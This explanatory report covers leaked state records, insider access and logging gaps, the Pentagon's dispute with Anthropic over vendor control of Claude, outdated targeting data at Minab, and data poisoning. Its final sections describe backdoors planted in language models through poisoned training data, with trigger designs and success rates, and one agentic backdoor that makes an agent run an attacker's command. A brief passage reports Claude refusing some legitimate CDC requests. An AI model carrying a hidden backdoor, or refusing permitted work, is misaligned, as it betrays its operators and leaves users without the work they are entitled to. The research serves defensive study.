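Most of the people in these records are Chinese citizens, including the officials and executives who control the databases. But Aurora Johnson, one of the researchers, pointed out in TechNadu's *Facing Hardened Defenses vs Easy Incentives* that Chinese institutions also hold data on foreigners who visit the country, do business there or use Chinese apps.

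### Russian records and the officers they exposed

Russians call this kind of lookup *probiv*. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Turns on Russia's Subversive Transparency* (2021) lists the customers for probiv as jealous spouses, businesspeople checking on investors, blackmailers and investigative journalists. The journalists have published their results, which show what the records can reveal about a country's own spies.

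The best known case is the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, in 2020. Reporters at the Dutch-registered investigative group Bellingcat and the Russian news site The Insider used phone records and leaked flight bookings to identify a team from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that had followed Navalny around the country since 2017. EWDN's *Bellingcat’s investigation into Navalny’s poisoning reveals extravagant developments* quotes Bellingcat's estimate that a few hundred euros buys months of call records on an officer of the FSB or the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

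Russian agencies made this work easier by keeping orderly records. After the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer living in England, reporters traced the two suspects' passports to the GRU. Several dozen officers appeared to have passports with consecutive numbers, according to The Independent, so anyone with travel records could identify more of them.

Car registrations had the same weakness. When the Dutch authorities named four GRU officers in October 2018, Bellingcat checked the names against Russian databases dating from 2002 to 2014 and found that they were real names, not cover identities. One of the officers had registered a car at the address of a GRU unit. Bellingcat then searched for other cars registered at that address and published the resulting list in *305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach* (2018). The Insider used a similar method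 to investigate Unit 29155, a GRU unit that carries out killings abroad, and found that one officer's registered address in 2011 was the dormitory of the GRU's academy.

These identifications hold up fairly well against outside evidence. In 2020 the US charged six GRU hackers, and Bellingcat's *Russian Vehicle Registration Leak Reveals Additional GRU Hackers* (2020) reports that details of three of them matched a leaked registration database. The one discrepancy was a birth date, August 6 in the FBI's warrant and August 26 in the database, and Bellingcat could not tell which was wrong. Such an error does little harm when a reporter can compare several other records, but it could matter more in a system that matches people automatically.

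Much of this material came from old copies of databases rather than from an official running a new search, and some of it did not come from the state at all. Bellingcat's *Food Delivery Leak Unmasks Russian Security Agents* (2022) describes a phone number that appeared often in the calls of the Navalny team. Bellingcat could not identify its owner until customer records leaked from a food delivery company. Leaked commercial data can therefore expose an intelligence officer even if the service has protected its own files.

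A foreign intelligence service could have bought the same records without publishing anything. The Russian state understood the danger. The Independent describes urgent FSB searches after the Skripal revelations, yet reporters could still buy call records for the Navalny investigation two years later. The Moscow Times also raises the ethical problem that the journalists rely on the same market that serves blackmailers.

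### Why a corrupt query looks like an honest one

Suppose a detective looks up the owner of a phone number for a robbery case, then looks up the owner of a second number to sell the result to a buyer on Telegram. The detective uses the same account and form both times, and the database returns the correct record. The searches differ in the detective's reason for making them, which a log of who searched, when and for whose record would not show.

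Software can look for unusual behaviour, but corrupt searches are hard to find this way because they are rare. Suppose that officers in a large force make 200,000 searches a day and that 20 of those are for sale. A program that catches 90 percent of the corrupt searches and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones would produce 18 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Investigators would have to check more than 100 alarms for every corrupt search they found.

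Some sellers are easy to spot, for example because they look up hundreds of people in one evening or a senior FSB officer unconnected to their work. A careful seller makes a few searches per shift and enters a real case number. Requiring a case number still helps somewhat, because an auditor can later compare the false reason in the log with the case file.

### The Army platform that could not see its users

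These checks all require a log of what users do. In September 2025, a US Army official warned that a new battlefield platform, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), kept no such log. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared live data. Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, was building the prototype with Palantir and other companies.

*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), a Reuters article, reports on an internal Army memo about the platform. Gabriele Chiulli, an official under the Army's chief technology officer, wrote in the memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure, and advised treating the platform as "very high risk". The Brennan Center notes that the Army also called the platform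 a "black box".

The memo described three weaknesses, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. Any authorised user could reach all the data, nobody logged what users did, and several applications from other companies had severe flaws. Because of the first two, a corrupt clerk with a valid account could have read the positions of units on another front, and the Army would have had no record of it. Chiulli also warned that an adversary could get lasting access that the Army could not detect.

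Anduril responded that the memo described an outdated version of the prototype. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform and that the problems had been dealt with at once, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Labels AndurilPalantir Battlefield Network Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. Palantir's statement and the memo could both be true, because a sound data platform can still run flawed applications or give every user too much access.

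Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that staff had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work. The memo also concerned an early prototype. Anduril had boasted that it had one working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract. Software built that fast is likely to have gaps, and a security review is meant to find them before the software is widely used.

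The Army has since moved ahead with the same companies. In June 2026, after exercises with two infantry divisions, it put Anduril in charge of the platform's common data layer, with Palantir as a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials said that every application goes through code scans and a technical review before use, that security teams keep scanning it afterwards, and that Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform alongside its tests.

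This makes Garciga's account believable, although the Army hasn't published an independent retest. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the prototype, but this is only mildly reassuring because the missing logs would have been the best place to find such evidence.

### Jack Teixeira and the people who noticed

Jack Teixeira's leak shows what an ordinary insider can do with more access than the job requires. Teixeira was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. His job gave him a top secret clearance and access to a classified network. From 2022 he shared secret intelligence, including assessments of the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on Discord, a chat service. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence.

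Colleagues noticed Teixeira's odd behavior, whereas the corrupt detective is hard to detect because nobody sees anything odd. Superiors learned in September 2022 that Teixeira had taken notes on classified material, and in October they told him to stop "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his work, but he kept his access throughout.

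In a December 2023 report, the Air Force's inspector general put the main blame on Teixeira but also found a lack of supervision. People in his unit and chain of command knew of as many as four questionable incidents. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had reported everything they knew, the leak would probably have ended several months earlier.

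The unit's routines also gave Teixeira opportunities. Night shifts of about three people often worked without a supervisor, and nobody monitored what they printed. Managers had encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered, which made it harder for a colleague to say that Teixeira did not need to read a particular document. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, including the commander of his wing.

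The Air Force already had the warning it needed, but people made the wrong decisions about how to respond. Better software could also have limited his searches or flagged his printing.

### A supplier treated as a potential saboteur

The contract dispute that led the Pentagon to replace Claude in Maven raised the separate question of how much control an AI company keeps over a model after delivering it. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

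In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree.

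After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal determination on March 3. The label is meant for suppliers who might sabotage a system, so in the court cases that followed, the parties argued publicly and in unusual detail about what a vendor can do to a deployed model. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

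Emil Michael, the undersecretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected to the company's conduct, saying its leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to either ban, and that an executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. The court found no evidence of what had worried the executive. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

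Anthropic answered with testimony from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector work. Once the Pentagon has a model, he said, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, switch it off or see what users type. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the company cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The two bans exist only in the contract. After the Pentagon and cloud companies have tested a new version, it completely replaces the old one. The government offered no evidence against any of this.

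### Live control and poisoned updates

The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael had declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers later told the court that live access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the threat was a poisoned future version. According to Lawfare, at a hearing in July they also raised the possibility that a supplier could build undisclosed restrictions into its product.

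This second argument is technically much stronger. The company that trains a model decides what the model will refuse to do, and can do so without any connection to the customer's network. In a harmless example from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, and the court record contains no sign of malice. Tests would probably catch open refusals like these before a model entered service, but they might miss a backdoor.

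But the same concern applies to every company that supplies a model. Judge Rita Lin noted that many vendors could try to add an unwanted function to an update undetected. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

Lin thought the evidence that Anthropic could not be trusted was weak. The Pentagon had given the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law to force the company to keep supplying Claude. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. A company planning secret sabotage would also have had good reason to sign the contract and avoid a public quarrel.

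### Two courts and two laws

On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way in a parallel case. The judges voted two to one to let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two judges in the majority had signalled this view in May, when both treated the unpredictability of AI models as a reason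 for concern and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. Lin applied a statute about sabotage by "an adversary" and held that a contractor does not become one by insisting on its terms. The appeals court applied a 2018 procurement law that covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The appeals court was also more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

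On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

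Dependence on a single supplier is a practical problem whichever side is right about the law. CSIS quotes Michael's public admission that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch, because connecting a new model to classified networks takes a lot of work. A supplier in that position has leverage even without sabotage, because it can decline to renew the contract. The Pentagon has since made agreements with several AI companies, which reduces each one's leverage but increases the number of companies whose staff and networks it has to worry about.

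### Insiders and intruders at AI companies

Two incidents in October 2026 show that this worry is reasonable. On October 9, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng, and the accusation remains unproven. If it is true, the device could have recorded business plans or details of government contracts without the engineer accessing a model.

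The other incident involved outsiders. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's rules for outside security testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

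An intruder who wanted to poison a model would still have had to get from those business systems to Anthropic's training systems. Salary records and internal messages could help, because they may show who works on training and what they are paid. A foreign intelligence service could use these records and messages, as it could the OPM files, to choose which employee to approach.

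## False and outdated records in targeting data

One false record can contribute to a strike on the wrong building even when every model in the targeting system works as designed, so an attacker doesn't need to get into an AI company to cause one. Suppose a database lists a clinic as a barracks. Users see nothing unusual as the image-recognition software finds a building at the listed location, the ranking software proposes a suitable missile, and the missile hits the listed coordinates.

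Live data in a targeting system can be false because someone lied or because nobody updated it. Testing the models won't reveal the problem, but correcting the record will fix it. An ally's deceit may have led to a US strike in Yemen in 2010 that killed a local politician. By most accounts, an outdated entry led to the US strike on an Iranian school in 2026.

### The Yemen strike of 2010

On May 25, 2010, a US missile killed at least six people in Marib, a province in central Yemen, including the province's deputy governor, Jabir Shabwani. Yemeni officials had alerted the US to a gathering of al-Qaeda leaders, according to the news digest Newser, and the Americans learned only hours after the strike that Shabwani was among the dead.

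The US role was not public at the time. The Long War Journal's *Yemeni airstrike kills deputy governor, al Qaeda operatives* (2010) reported rumours that American drones had circled the area, but US intelligence officials would not comment. Yemen's government apologised for Shabwani's death. Members of his tribe attacked a military camp, an oil pipeline and power lines, and President Ali Abdullah Saleh appointed a committee that included tribal leaders to investigate, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

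In late 2011, the Wall Street Journal reported that current and former US military officials suspected Yemen of misleading them about the 2010 strike. "We think we got played," one said. According to the Journal's account, quoted by the blog emptywheel, Yemen supplied intelligence for the strike but didn't say Shabwani would be there. Naharnet's *U.S. Officials Fear They were 'Played' in 2010 Yemen Strike* says the officials saw a possible motive in Shabwani's falling-out with Saleh's family.

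Shabwani's father said the government must have known his son would be at the meeting, because it had sent him to persuade the militants to renounce al-Qaeda. A Yemeni intelligence officer was also reportedly there and survived. A senior Yemeni official denied knowing that Shabwani would attend. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, notes that the Journal's report also suggested American incompetence. An official involved in the operation said that US special operations command "wasn't as up to speed" as it should have been about who attended such meetings.

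Nobody has publicly established that the Yemenis who passed on the tip knew about Shabwani, or that anyone meant to have him killed. The father and the official could both be telling the truth if one part of the government sent Shabwani and another reported the meeting.

The accounts don't mention AI, but the case shows a kind of deception that would also work on an AI system. The tip may have been accurate but incomplete, since The Long War Journal reported in its headline that al-Qaeda operatives were among the dead. If it was a deception, it worked by omission, and a reviewer can't check a fact that was never supplied. A reliable record of the tip's source wouldn't have helped much either, because the Americans already knew it came from Yemen's government.

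### How a school stayed on the target list

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on a school morning. Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to research cited in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

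The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that The New York Times (2026) reviewed. The images also showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school had its own website, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by The Business Standard.

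The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still labelled the building as a military target. Officers at US Central Command created the strike coordinates from this outdated data. The New York Times attributed these findings to people briefed on a preliminary military investigation.

In 2019, an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter from 25 Democrats that relies on press reports. The analyst recorded this in a software tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating that database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked in a separate letter why the military kept revalidating the school as a target. Each review probably made the entry look more trustworthy, although it was still wrong.

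The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which cites CNN's sources. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war.

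The military also keeps a no-strike list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. He said Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office had stopped it from updating the list. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The cuts may have removed a last chance to catch the mistake, but they don't explain why the database was wrong for most of the decade before them.

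The US military made a similar mistake in 1999, long before it used AI. During the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were "spread thin".

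### The dispute over AI's role at Minab

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the Guard's compound would have been a deliberate target, which staff choose in advance and keep on a list, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

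Albergotti went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school. This is plausible only if someone had told the software to run the search and to treat the result as a reason to doubt the database. Human reviewers are supposed to check each deliberate target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison at Minab.

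More recent reporting gives AI a larger role. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Crust News is a partisan outlet, but it is summarising Bloomberg here. This account probably deserves more weight than the officials' impressions in March because it reports the findings of a nearly finished investigation. By May, critics had made a similar claim about the whole air campaign, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

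The accounts may be compatible. People could have created the false entry and failed to correct it, and officers could have trusted it more because it appeared in a modern AI system. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders can't tell whether "overreliance" means this or something else, such as a model recommending the school as a target.

### The state of the inquiries

An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings to the command in April. By early July the Pentagon had still not asked the DIA for the detailed review of imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. One of Cohen's sources said the command had "locked down" the investigation. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

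In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed a war crime at Minab. It judged that leaving the old entry in the database was worse than "mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the Pentagon would not publish its own report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest.

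In June, senators filed a defence bill that would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he hands over unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including the one on Minab, according to the radio station WOKV. President Trump said that month that he didn't think the US had carried out the strike. His statement is hard to reconcile with the evidence, because the weapon was a Tomahawk and the US is the only country in the conflict known to operate them, as Just Security points out.

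The Intercept reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in May that the military had used 13,629 munitions and had one active investigation of civilian casualties. With only one investigation open, no one can say how many other outdated records led to strikes.

### Whether the same checks would catch a lie

No published account suggests that anyone planted the Minab record. If an intruder had changed the entry for a similar building from "school" to "barracks" the week before the war, some, but not all, of the checks that could have prevented the Minab strike would have caught the false entry.

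The age warnings would probably not have helped. They flag old intelligence, and the intruder's edit might have made the entry look newly confirmed. A rule that checks only dates could therefore treat a forged record as more reliable than a neglected one.

Fresh satellite images would have worked better because they don't depend on the database. A reviewer who saw a painted playground would have reason to question the word "barracks", whoever had written it. However, an intruder can choose which record to change, and could pick an ordinary house. A house looks much the same from above whether a family or a militia commander lives in it, so an image would not contradict a false entry about its occupants. An internet search has the same limitation, since most houses have no website.

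A log of changes would be useful against the intruder because it might show that an account with no reason to edit the file had done so at 3 a.m. It would not have caught the Minab error, where the problem was that nobody had edited the entry. It would not have exposed a deception in Yemen either, since the tip came from a partner who was entitled to send it.

Analysts' doubts could help catch both outdated and falsified records, if they reach the people choosing targets. If the 2019 remark had been attached to the database entry, an intruder would have had to delete it as well as change the label. An intruder would also have to alter both the no-strike list and the target database, which is harder if different people run the two and neither copies from the other.

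### The argument that data will become a target

In *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) argue that the spread of AI analysis makes it possible to corrupt data as a military strategy. They point out that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support military decisions, as the US has done with Maven, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. The more an armed force relies on such systems, the more an enemy gains by corrupting their data.

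The Atlantic Council (2026) describes countering an adversary's command, surveillance and targeting networks as a critical US priority and says this work must start before any fighting. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, discusses covert US action to make rivals' military AI less reliable and warns that the US must defend its own systems against the same kind of attack.

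Countries at war have already physically attacked data centres. During the Gulf conflict, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. A strike on March 11 disrupted pay for the Revolutionary Guard and the Iranian army by hitting a Tehran data centre that held their salary records. The victims knew about these attacks immediately, whereas falsified data helps an attacker only while the victim still trusts it.

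Spies would usually rather read an enemy's database than change it. An intruder who can edit a target list can probably also copy it and warn the units on it to move. Adding a false entry risks exposing the intrusion and losing a source that might have lasted for years, so theft will probably remain more common than falsification in peacetime. Falsification makes more sense on the first day of a war, when the intruder may expect to lose access soon anyway and a few hours of confusion could be very useful.

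One false entry might not matter in a system with more than 179 sources, since the others might contradict it, but the Minab case is strong evidence against relying on this. Satellite images, the school's website and an analyst's remark all contradicted the database, and the military still used the database entry. Extra sources help only if someone compares them with the authoritative record and that record can be overruled.

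The results are also hard for the attacker to control. A planted record might sit unused for years, or cause a strike that kills the attacker's own civilians. Falsification would therefore be unattractive to a government that wanted a precise effect, though less so to one that only wanted its enemy to distrust its own system. If US officers learned that someone had altered 50 entries in a list of 10,000 but not which 50, they might have to recheck all of them.

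No case has been publicly confirmed, so it is fair to be cautious about how soon this will happen. Decoys and false reports are much older than AI, and Yemen shows that a partner may be able to mislead a modern military without tampering with a computer. AI could make such deception more damaging by spreading a false record to more users and leaving them less time to question it.

Bresnick and Probasco also warn of potentially profound effects on civilian uses of data. Armed forces and civilians use many of the same data sources, including commercial maps, satellite images and location records. If an attacker altered a shared map to mislead a missile crew, an ambulance driver using that map could go to the wrong address.

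### How much time a reviewer would have

At Katrina Manson's figure of 5,000 targets a day, a target would arrive about every 17 seconds. If 20 reviewers were on duty at all times and split the work, each could spend just under six minutes checking a target.

This illustration combines figures from different settings. The 5,000 is the number of targets Maven can reportedly process in a day, not the number the US strikes. The 20 people come from the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, where they did all of a targeting cell's work, not only the checking. The table also gives results for the earlier rate of 1,000 targets a day and for the average of about 340 a day that US forces hit in the war with Iran.

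| Targets a day | One arrives every | Time per target with 20 reviewers always on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 4 minutes 14 seconds | 85 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 5 minutes 46 seconds |

Keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would take at least 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If the unit had only 20 reviewers in total, each working eight hours a day, the time per target at the highest rate would fall to just under two minutes.

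In six minutes, a reviewer might be able to look at a recent image and notice a playground, but would rarely have time to ask another agency why it had labelled a building as military and get an answer. Software could help by flagging the records that most need attention. If it flagged one target in ten and reviewers checked only those, they could spend almost an hour on each. But the software might not flag a forged record with a recent date, and then nobody would examine it.

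Time pressure doesn't fully explain the Minab strike. Commanders were reportedly in a hurry in the days before it, but staff had reviewed the site several times in the preceding years without wartime pressure. More reviewers or a slower campaign might have prevented the strike, but only if the reviewers had used better information than the earlier staff did.

### The September hearing and the commanders' decision

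On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions. They were concerned that as AI does more to identify and recommend targets, it leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, according to GZERO Media. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, similarly distinguishes in Task & Purpose between AI that supports decisions to strike and AI that controls them. A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee in June would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons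 Rules*.

Whether a person approved a strike is easier to establish than how much judgment they exercised. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had selected them. One anecdote doesn't show how common this is. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early days, told Albergotti that relying too much on machine outputs could cut short "critical human review".

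CNN reported that senior commanders made the decision to strike at Minab after bypassing warnings that their intelligence was out of date. Requiring a commander's approval makes someone answerable for a strike, but the commander who approved this one still had a record that described a school as part of a naval base.

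## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

Poisoned training data is harder to undo than a false record in a targeting database, which an administrator can correct once they find it. Deleting the bad documents after training doesn't change the model's weights. If the poison created a backdoor, the model may also pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

There is no public report of a poisoned model in a targeting system, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

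### An experiment with 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, published what was then the largest test of poisoning during a language model's initial training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens.

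The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

The hidden behaviour was harmless, as the model was only supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of what it wrote next. The text was noticeably worse when perplexity rose by 50.

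With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. Without the trigger, the models' output was normal. With 100, the attack did not work reliably at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data.

### Why a fixed count differs from a fixed share

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. The table shows how many poisoned documents that would take at each model size, using the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens each.

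| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents that were enough in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, developers can't protect a model by training it on more text. Adding text may even increase the risk, because it draws on more websites where an attacker could plant documents. The result may occur because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

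Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of two chatbots so that a trigger made them answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning is the later training that shapes how a model responds. For one of the chatbots, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The finding therefore extends beyond gibberish, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually choose themselves.

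*TARE* (2026), a paper on the drawbacks of backdoor defences, reports a similar threshold in a 410-million-parameter model. The attack worked only some of the time with 50 documents and every time with 250.

The fixed count does not seem to apply to general sabotage. A backdoor ties one unusual input to one response, and clean text contains little that contradicts it. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh much more of its clean training text.

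*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports measurements of this kind of damage in models trained on increasing shares of corrupted text. The damage roughly followed Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are fitted constants. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan prove that a would normally be 2 if the quantity that training minimises changed smoothly with the poisoned share, in which case a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage.

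The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They propose that this is because language contains many rare but informative examples. A model that stays sensitive to those examples learns more from clean text, but poisoned text also affects it more. In their theory, this sensitivity can push the exponent below 2, so that small shares of poisoned text do more damage than the smooth case predicts. But general damage shows up in ordinary tests, so a military that tests its models would be more likely to notice it than a backdoor.

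### Tests of a harmful behaviour

The main experiment left open whether a backdoor from initial training would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful product. The only backdoor it tested in initial training made the model produce gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1 percent was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker.

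The backdoor survived. With 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned, the largest model produced the attacker's command on 92.7 percent of test prompts when the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request. It did so on 10.5 percent when the trigger was rare text that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The models almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

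In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. This is a generous measure, since a behaviour with a 1 percent chance per attempt would appear in about 27 percent of such tests. It suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it overstates how often a single user would be affected.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the natural trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect leading commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this.

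The harmful behaviour seems to need far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1 percent was about 500,000 documents in this experiment. When the researchers used only 2,500, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the number of tokens in the 250 documents that reliably caused gibberish.

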